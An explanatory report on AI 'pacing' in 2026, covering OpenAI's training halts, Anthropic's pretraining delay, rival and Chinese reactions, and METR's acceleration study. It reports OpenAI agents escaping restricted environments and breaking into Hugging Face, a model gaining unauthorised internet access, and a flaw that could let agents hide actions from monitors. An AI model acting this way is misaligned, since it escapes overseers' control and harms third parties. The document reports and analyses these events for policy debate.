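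During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, so that it could find weaknesses before another model did. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's maintainers have since released a corrected version.

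OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models, and newly banned internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. As in August, OpenAI did not report stopping a pretraining run. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after the event.

The second halt suggests that OpenAI's fixes during the first were incomplete. The company had spent much of August separating its training systems from the internet, but a model got past that separation within weeks of the restart. OpenAI did notice, stop its strongest models and look for other gaps, which is how its August rules were supposed to work.

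### October and November: proposals and another release

With training under way again, OpenAI returned to the question of how the industry might slow down together. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals for pacing that companies had discussed. The Information expected OpenAI to find out how hard pacing is, and thought that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method would be even harder. In November, Altman and Brockman raised the same question as the article's subtitle, *How Smart Is Too Smart?*, and left it for society to answer.

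OpenAI also promised lawmakers that it would soon publish concrete policy proposals for pacing. It made the promise in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an October policy paper mostly about cybersecurity. The paper said that pacing would need collective action by the companies, together with government measures to change their incentives, help with monitoring and encourage international cooperation. If the 30 November essay was meant to keep that promise, it did so only in part, because it offered two principles and a suggested measure, which are not enough for a legislator to write a bill.

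OpenAI kept releasing models. GPT-6 Astra, the first Astra model, was on sale by 11 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, about six weeks after the September halt ended and two weeks before the essay on limits. The halts may have delayed both models, and OpenAI says they delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But OpenAI still released two flagship models in little more than two months, so customers probably noticed very little.

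### How the halts compare with Anthropic's delay

OpenAI's slowdowns and Anthropic's delay both bought time for alignment and security, but the companies stopped different things for different reasons.

| Slowdown | Stage stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hold on Astra | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | From 7 August; many jobs still stopped on 18 August | Each job had to meet the new rules |
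| OpenAI, summer pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One large reinforcement learning run | The break-in and the findings about Astra | More than two weeks, until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place, and more evidence of alignment |
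| OpenAI, September halt | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | Reported as 11 days, until 1 October | Flaws fixed and internet access barred |
| Anthropic, November delay | Pretraining of the next model | No incident, according to Amodei; a higher internal standard | At least six weeks, until January or later | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

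OpenAI stopped models that were already acting in its systems, which was sensible because they had just escaped. But it could resume once it had closed the holes they escaped through. Anthropic has put off building the base model for its next generation, and that model cannot escape or be stolen before it exists. To match that, OpenAI would have to postpone a pretraining run, and it has announced nothing since July that amounts to such a delay.

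Anthropic's delay was also longer, at least 42 days against a combined 25 for OpenAI's summer pause and September halt. But losing a day of reinforcement learning on a nearly finished model may hurt a company more than a day's delay to a model that is many months from release, so the totals are weak evidence of which company gave up more.

OpenAI has explained itself better than Anthropic has. It described the security rules that its training jobs had to meet and gave restart dates afterwards, while Anthropic has published no test for when its run may begin. But OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.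 OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

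## How did Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta respond?

OpenAI published its essay within hours of Amodei's, but by 5 December there were no reports of Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta commenting on Anthropic's delay, and none had announced a delay of its own. Their views can only be inferred from what their leaders said about pacing earlier in the year and what the companies were building in November. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes a coordinated slowdown. Elon Musk welcomed the idea in September but has kept expanding xAI's training. Google DeepMind's position is unclear.

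### What five days of silence can show

On 30 November Lotz reported a reaction from OpenAI but from no other developer. Mowshowitz's long commentary of 2 December had a section on OpenAI's essay but none on Google, xAI or Meta.

Amodei published his first pacing essay on Saturday, 12 September. The press had reported Altman's support by Monday, and Zuckerberg objected on Tuesday. Given how quickly those replies came, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have had time to comment on the delay.

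However, the three companies had less to respond to this time. In September, Amodei proposed that all frontier companies coordinate, which gave any chief executive who disliked the idea a reason to object publicly. In November, his most specific requests were to lawmakers.

A company could also slow down without announcing it. Outsiders seldom know when a pretraining run is due to begin, so they would not notice a late start. Anthropic's run was due in November, but Amodei did not describe the delay until the 30th. OpenAI took more than three weeks to announce that its September halt had ended. If Google DeepMind postponed a run on 1 December, the public might not hear of it until January, if at all. The three companies' silence is weak evidence that they are carrying on as before, but not that they have refused to slow down.

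### Google DeepMind

Before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had called for "urgent action" during the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.

It is unclear from the appeal whether Hassabis would choose to slow down. Someone who considers the time before AGI precious has an obvious reason to want more of it, but a company can also take urgent action by hiring more safety researchers while it trains new models at full speed.

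Anca Dragan and other Google DeepMind staff signed the July letter, but it did not commit their employer to slowing down. There are no reports of Hassabis or his co-founder Shane Legg commenting on Anthropic's delay.

Google had released Gemini 4 by late October. It is not publicly known whether Google DeepMind was pretraining a successor when Amodei published his essay. Frontier companies usually begin work on the next base model around the time they release the previous one, so a successor may well be in training or close to it. Google DeepMind could match Anthropic's delay by postponing that run, but outsiders would have no published start date to check the delay against.

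### xAI

Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf and an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The AP report does not mention any steps Musk promised to take. Karpf thought Amodei was sincere but did not have the same trust in Musk.

Two months later, Musk mocked Anthropic's fears and suggested that it might create the superintelligence it is afraid of, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), published on 11 November. Mowshowitz makes a serious version of this criticism. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead by example on safety, and that this draws other companies into competing on both. Musk could hold this view and still favour a slowdown that applied to everyone.

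He also has a large financial interest in Anthropic's growth. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power. The total could reach $120.5 billion, according to Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator, cited in the site's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, the data centre near Memphis where xAI is training its next large model, Grok 5, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A slower Anthropic would give xAI a chance to catch up, but SpaceX could lose business if the slowdown lasted long enough for Anthropic to need fewer chips.

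xAI's plans for 2026 were the opposite of pacing. In April, 凤凰网 reports, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. The two largest had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, or weights. Grok 4.5, which xAI began testing privately in June, had 1.5 trillion. That month Musk also said that xAI would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

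The work took longer than Musk had planned, but it was continuing when Anthropic announced its delay. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that he said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, he announced that Colossus 2 was being connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid for almost another gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The figure is Musk's own. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the authority had not given an amount or a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts.

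Asked on 10 November whether xAI's Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said no and called the Claude model a masterpiece, 凤凰网 reports. He thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months. On that estimate, xAI would finish Grok 5 in January or February, around the time Anthropic might start its postponed run. These plans show that xAI was trying to catch up while Anthropic was holding back, but Musk made them before 30 November, so they are not a response to the delay.

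### Meta

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's first pacing essay, Zuckerberg wrote on X that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive "to move at the pace required to train its models safely", and can ensure on its own that it does. He said companies are under pressure from the "significant liability" they face if their models cause harm, according to ABC News, and from the need for customers. He argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, which gives companies a strong incentive to make their models more aligned (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

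Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Zuckerberg's position was close to that of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang said the same day that a company should pause if it finds a product unsafe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells the chips that most of these companies train on, so it would probably lose sales in a long slowdown.

Zuckerberg is right that customers punish some kinds of misalignment. They will soon stop buying a coding agent that deletes their files. But customers can only judge the products they use, so market pressure on unreleased models is weak. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested, and they harmed another company. The employees who spoke to Axios in November were also worried about models that outsiders could not buy.

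Liability covers some of this gap, since Hugging Face could sue whether or not it was a customer. Amodei wants to keep liability, but in a passage of the November essay that Mowshowitz reprints, he says it is not enough by itself and also asks for regulation. Mowshowitz agrees because the incentives are not aligned. A company cannot pay for damage greater than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest risks, which are the ones that pacing is meant to reduce.

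Zuckerberg also proposed an alternative to slowing down together. He wrote that companies should devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, and he said Meta was doing so. This is close to what Fist and Khan meant by pacing, which included moving computing power from the riskiest research to practical uses. If every company did this, less computing power would be available for using AI to speed up AI research. But Zuckerberg gave no percentage, and a company as large as Meta could still do a great deal of research with the rest.

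Amodei made a related argument that slowing down need not mean giving up much. Speaking at the same conference as Huang, he said companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Both men think there is plenty of useful work to do with existing models, but they disagree about whether companies will choose that work without an agreement or a law.

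Later in September, Zuckerberg repeated his opposition to an industry-wide slowdown but accepted that companies could pause development over safety concerns, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). By that standard, he should have no objection to Anthropic's delay, which the company chose on its own, but he would object to the laws that Amodei wants next. It also follows that Meta would match the delay only if it decided that its own models needed one.

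Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, and had added the cheaper Muse Ember by 9 November. There is no public sign that it postponed a training run for safety that autumn.

### Delays for safety and delays for other reasons

xAI and Meta both delayed models in 2026, and it would be easy to count these delays as part of an industry-wide slowdown. Most of them had nothing to do with safety. One way to tell is to look at what had to happen before each delay could end.

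| Delay | Length | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 5 | Due in the first quarter of 2026, still unreleased in early December | New training software and a finished model |
| Meta's Avocado model | From late 2025 to May 2026 at the earliest | Competitive performance |
| Meta's Muse agent | Several months, until early September | Adequate safety and security, according to Zuckerberg |
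| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, until January or later | Adequate alignment and security, according to Amodei |

xAI spent about six to eight months rewriting the software it uses for training, reinforcement learning and running finished models, Musk said in early December. Engineers who had worked on SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket helped, according to 凤凰网. Musk had already given the rewrite as one reason why Grok 4.8 took so long, EconoTimes reports, and said that the team had also revised the examples used to fine-tune the model. He expects later models to benefit from the new software. If he is right, the rewrite cost xAI some months in 2026 in order to make it faster afterwards. A safety delay would normally leave a company with stronger safeguards, and Musk has not claimed that as a purpose of the rewrite.

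Meta first expected to release a model code-named Avocado before the end of 2025. Early in 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed the release again, until at least May, while it tested the model's performance. Meta said that training was going according to plan. The company seems to have worried that Avocado was not good enough to compete, and would presumably have released it sooner had it scored better.

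Meta's Muse agent is the only plausible example of a safety delay. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta held it back for several months to make it safe and secure, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." That is longer than the six weeks Anthropic has promised so far. But Meta postponed a product release and could keep training more capable models in the meantime, while Anthropic has postponed the training itself.

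Zuckerberg also gave his explanation after the agent was on sale, in a post arguing that companies do not need to coordinate. Neither ABC News nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports what the safety problems were or how Meta fixed them. Meta may have needed some of those months to finish the product anyway. The same could be true of Anthropic's delay, though Anthropic has at least described some of the work it is doing with the time.

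## How did Chinese developers and the Chinese government respond?

The Chinese government condemned Amodei's September essay within two days, but there were no reports of it commenting on Anthropic's delay in the week after 30 November. At the start of that week DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, announced progress with Chinese-made chips. By then Chinese officials and Communist Party writers were describing some of the same dangers as Amodei. The government disagrees with him mostly about which country a slowdown would hold back.

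### DeepSeek and Huawei

On 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Huawei is a Chinese electronics company that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2019, and Ascend is a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek said Ascend chips were already serving a large number of V4.1 Flash users, and that this had proved that Chinese hardware works in commercial use.

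*DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports the company's own performance figures. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second. These are good speeds, but the system had already processed and stored 97 per cent of the input during earlier requests, so the chips had to process fewer than 3,000 new tokens per request on average.

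The announcement is about inference, the running of finished models. It doesn't show that DeepSeek can train a frontier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks with few failures. Moving inference to Ascend chips could still help DeepSeek in the race, because it could then use more of its Nvidia chips for training.

The timing was probably a coincidence. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes other software that DeepSeek had released for Ascend on 30 September. Shan and Patel, who write for the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, see the companies' relationship as a trade. DeepSeek has models but can't buy the computing power it needs, while Huawei has chips but no frontier laboratory to show what they can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. A person close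 to DeepSeek says in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) that working with Ascend and other Chinese chips was one of its priorities for the year.

DeepSeek was continuing with a plan it had made well before Anthropic's announcement. Chinese news reports on the delay quote no Chinese developer and don't indicate what Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or ByteDance thought of it.

Anthropic's new rules would also require little of these companies for now. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and the higher safety standard applies to models more powerful than Anthropic's current ones. A developer some months behind could therefore adopt both rules today without changing its practices.

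### The delay in the Chinese press

Chinese business news sites reported the delay quickly and mostly without comment. 财新网's *Anthropic和Open AI同日发声关注AI安全 Anthropic暂停新模型训练至少六周* (2026) gave Amodei's reasons and his statement that no security incident prompted the decision. The article correctly describes a postponement, although its headline calls it a pause. In September, the magazine from the same publisher, Caixin, had run a commentary with a headline favoring strict safety limits over calls to slow down.

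第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) presented Anthropic and OpenAI as two giants calling for slower AI research on the same day, although OpenAI had proposed a ceiling rather than a slower pace. In *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, 樊 (2026), another reporter at the same outlet, placed the decision in the context of the Democrats' return to control of Congress. That change helps explain why Amodei published proposals for a law, but it is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic postponed a training run.

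凤凰网科技's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026) was more sceptical, questioning whether Anthropic's actions matched its words. Critics pointed out that the company had lobbied to limit the government's power to intervene in AI and had opposed some stricter safety rules. Anthropic replied that its view of regulating AI before harm occurs had changed in recent years. 爱范儿 added that a leaked bill that Anthropic promoted would have restricted the powers of American states. Both accounts draw on the American site TechCrunch and name only American critics, so they are poor evidence of a distinctively Chinese objection.

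凤凰网科技 also noted that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR considered important from METR's published study of the company, saying it was commercially sensitive. The omission matters more abroad, because an American regulator could in principle demand the missing evidence, while a Chinese official who wants to know whether Anthropic has really slowed down can only read what Anthropic lets METR publish.

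Xinhua, the state news agency, had already covered that study in early November, reporting that Anthropic's models were improving much faster on certain tasks. 新浪网's *CEO呼吁放缓AI发展，Anthropic模型能力却加速提升至此前约两倍* (2026) carried the news, and its headline contrasted Amodei's call for a slowdown with his company's acceleration. The contrast was fair when it appeared on 6 November. Anthropic's later delay only partly resolves it, because the company had released new models three weeks before announcing the delay.

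In September, the Chinese business commentary account 锦缎 argued in *阿莫迪的响指* (2026) that when the leaders of a race all ask for a speed limit, either there is a real cliff ahead or they want to make their lead permanent. It suspected that both were true. It accepted Amodei's case about the dangers but doubted that they explained the timing, because Anthropic's growth was slowing as the company prepared to sell shares. By press estimates, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $17 billion between April and May but by only $5 billion between June and July, to about $65 billion.

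The slowdown in revenue growth is weak evidence of a motive. Growth of 8 per cent a month would still multiply revenue by about two and a half in a year, and few companies would want to delay training their next product because growth had slowed to that rate. The worry about a permanent lead is more serious, and the Chinese government shares it.

### What Beijing has said

The Chinese government reacted quickly to the September essay. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The day before, the state-run newspaper Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China.

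Amodei had given them reason to read it that way. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. But Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI, and neither he nor the newspaper is reported to have denied that AI is dangerous.

The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on "preventing and managing AI security risks", ABC News reported. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These standards could cover training as well as release, as Amodei wants American law to do.

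Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

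The Qiushi essay set no policy, and the planning agency only promised future rules. Neither is known to have led a Chinese company to postpone a training run. But both weaken a common argument against slowing down, that China's leaders don't take these risks seriously and would never discuss them.

When Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit in September, the White House also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised the move in a footnote to his November essay. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might mistake the attack for an American government operation, and a quick explanation over the hotline could prevent retaliation. The hotline is a first practical step by the two governments, but reporting accidents is much easier to agree on than training more slowly.

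### Export controls and safety talks

Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Around the time of the November essay, he also backed three bills to tighten chip export controls, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of press coverage.

On the evening of 6 December, Anthropic's CEO restated his position on social media. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that he opposed a pause by Anthropic alone or by the American industry alone, but would support a truly global and verifiable one. He thought such a pause was worth attempting, though very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last. He expects a global slowdown instead, with democracies and China each imposing curbs on development, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only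 pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also welcomed British prime minister Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on AI safety.

The two halves of this policy are compatible if a longer lead over China lets American companies spend more time on safety without falling behind. Washington might also be able to offer to ease the controls in return for an agreement, although Amodei wants to keep them during the talks.

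One objection is that China has little reason to help protect a US lead that export controls are meant to preserve. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. If Washington asks for cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to the computers needed for frontier work, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" On the day it reported Anthropic's delay, Caixin also reported that China had placed its own export controls on some legged robots and their parts.

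A speed limit makes the problem worse, because if two countries agree to advance at the same rate, the one that is behind stays behind. Semblen reports that Germany's digital minister raised a similar concern in response to Amodei's essay, saying that Europe was still catching up and shouldn't put itself at a disadvantage by slowing down. A ceiling like the one OpenAI proposed might be easier for China to accept, because Chinese developers could keep advancing until they reached it. The Chinese government hasn't said whether it would prefer a ceiling.

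The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to bargain with in later talks.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because export controls are compatible with modest cooperation, such as sharing news of incidents. The September steps on a hotline came while the controls were in force and within weeks of Beijing's attack on Amodei's essay. Both governments have an interest in keeping control of their own AI systems, whoever sells the chips. But a joint slowdown would require China to accept its present position for months or years, and it's hard to see why it would do that while Washington was trying to widen the gap.

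### How far behind are Chinese developers?

In the passage announcing the delay, which StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the average gap, and the usual gap could be well under six months. Amodei used the figure to argue that six weeks is a large sacrifice, and that argument is stronger if the gap is short.

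The Associated Press went further in the September report that ABC News carried, saying that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. The choice of measure matters because a Chinese model may match an American one on exam questions and still be months behind on long programming tasks.

Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have unreleased models far stronger than anything they sell, so their lead over Chinese developers may be longer than public tests show, though Chinese developers may be holding models back too.

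The gap in computing power looks much larger. On 6 November the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with xAI's Colossus 2. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch estimated that it has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same amount of energy.

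Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, a site with 7 per cent of another's capacity would need nearly four doublings, or almost three years, to reach the other's present size. This is only a rough illustration, because a single data centre may not grow as fast as world sales. It also compares only individual sites, and a country with many medium-sized sites could have more computing power than its largest one suggests.

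Chinese models can be only months behind while Chinese computers are years behind, partly because capability rises slowly with computing power. Under the scaling laws, each improvement requires several times as much computation as the last, so a developer with 14 times the computing power doesn't get a model 14 times as good. A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer, or devote a larger share of its chips to one important run.

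Skill also helps. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive had visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. According to 凤凰网科技, they suggested changes to Nvidia's chip designs to deal with a bottleneck in moving data. Lee attributed their skill to DeepSeek's origins in computerised share trading, where engineers learn to get the most speed from their hardware.

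Developers that are behind can also learn from those ahead. They read published research, and some train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. This lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's abilities without paying for all the work that produced them. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

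Anthropic's delay could also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they rely on distillation, because they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. But Anthropic and its American rivals still sell their current models, so any such effect would come late and would probably be small.

A chip shortage hurts a company more in ways that tests of its best model don't measure. The company can serve fewer customers, try fewer ideas at once, and run fewer AI agents on its own research. The last of these may become the greatest disadvantage as AI does more of the work of building AI. If so, Chinese models could fall further behind even if their developers remain just as skilled, which would let American companies slow down together for longer. But if Huawei learns to make many more chips, or distillation keeps working well, the gap between American and Chinese models could remain a matter of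 months for years to come.

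## How much does the delay cost Anthropic, and how much does it slow the frontier?

Anthropic will start its next pretraining run at least six weeks late. The delay may set back the world's most capable AI by less than that, depending mostly on how close Anthropic's nearest rival is. Either way, Anthropic will lose ground to its rivals and probably lose revenue.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Take a level of capability that no developer has reached yet. The frontier gets there when the first developer does. Suppose Anthropic would arrive first and the runner-up g weeks later. Anthropic then delays by d weeks, while everyone else keeps to their plans. If d is smaller than g, Anthropic still arrives first, d weeks late. If d is larger, the runner-up arrives first, g weeks after Anthropic would have. So:

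*delay to the frontier = the smaller of d and g*

The table sets d at six weeks. The gaps are illustrations, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

| Who delays by six weeks | How far behind the next developer is | Delay to the frontier | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | Anthropic's lead shrinks to 7 weeks |
| Anthropic alone | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Anthropic arrives 4 weeks after its rival |
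| Anthropic alone | 0 weeks | None | Anthropic arrives 6 weeks after its rival |
| All American companies | 26 to 52 weeks (Chinese developers) | 6 weeks | The American lead shrinks to between 20 and 46 weeks |

When Anthropic delays alone, it always loses six weeks relative to its rivals, but the frontier slows by six weeks only if Anthropic was at least that far ahead. In a close race, a lone delay barely slows the frontier and probably loses Anthropic first place.

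Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a gap of 13 weeks is probably towards the high end. The formula also assumes that Anthropic is in the lead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) argued after METR's November report on Anthropic that the company had caught up with OpenAI and become the frontier. A lead that recent may be small. If Anthropic is behind, its delay doesn't slow the frontier.

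Having rivals match the delay makes the most difference when the race is closest. If the runner-up is two weeks behind, a six-week delay slows the frontier by two weeks when only the leader delays, and by six when every American company does. If two American companies are level, a delay by only one of them doesn't slow the frontier at all. Amodei's estimate that Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind may be too long on average, but a joint six-week delay still slows the frontier by the full six weeks as long as the best Chinese developer is at least that far behind.

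### What the formula leaves out

Developers learn from one another, which the formula leaves out. Amodei concedes in the November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals study a leader's products and published research, and spend more once they see what is possible. If Anthropic's next model comes later, they have less to learn from in the meantime. If this slows a runner-up by one week, a two-week gap becomes three weeks, and the frontier slips by three weeks. This makes a lone delay more useful than the table suggests.

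The delay is also less useful because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects this research to recover some of the lost time, though far from all. If it recovered two weeks, d would be four weeks, which would reduce the delay to the frontier in the 13-week case but not in the two-week case.

Anthropic has described how AI can keep improving despite a limit on pretraining. On 4 December its chief science officer discussed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) whether companies could pace themselves by agreeing on limits based on how well their pretrained models predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights two problems that Anthropic raised. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Both problems also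 apply to a postponed pretraining run.

A developer can also make up lost time after a delay. Anthropic will probably have more chips in January than it had in November, so it could train the same model faster or train a larger one. The next model would then be delayed by less, and the delay may eventually disappear.

Unreleased models make the gap hard to measure. METR could place Anthropic's internal models on a timeline because it knew when each became available to most employees, but the public usually sees only release dates. Two companies that release similar models in the same week may be months apart internally, and nobody outside can tell which row of the table applies.

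Lifland (2026) tried to estimate the overall effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In this model, Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate.

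In the same modelling, the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in capabilities research has a much larger effect than the pretraining delay, because the wait applies to each new model and its effects accumulate, while the pretraining delay happens once. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

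Lifland's "two to three days" is compatible with Amodei's "far from all". Amodei was describing how late the next model will be, while Lifland was estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which may happen several models later. Lifland's estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how AI will automate research, and Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer waits are uncertain. Still, the ranking seems right, because a company that starts one run late but keeps improving its methods slows down by much less than the length of the delay.

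### How far AI moves in six weeks

Six weeks matter more when progress is fast. METR published two measurements of speed in November, one of Anthropic and one of OpenAI.

For its study of Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the staff saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

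Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. News reports shortened this to "twice as fast as a year earlier", but the baseline is a period of about a year and a half. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about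 equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If this is right, it supports Lifland's ranking, because the 14-day wait keeps each new model from helping with research during that time.

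In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Researchers who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may not teach them anything.

Readers can't check most of this. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a fair concern for a company that wants the field to slow down, though withholding the details could also help Anthropic stay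 ahead of its rivals.

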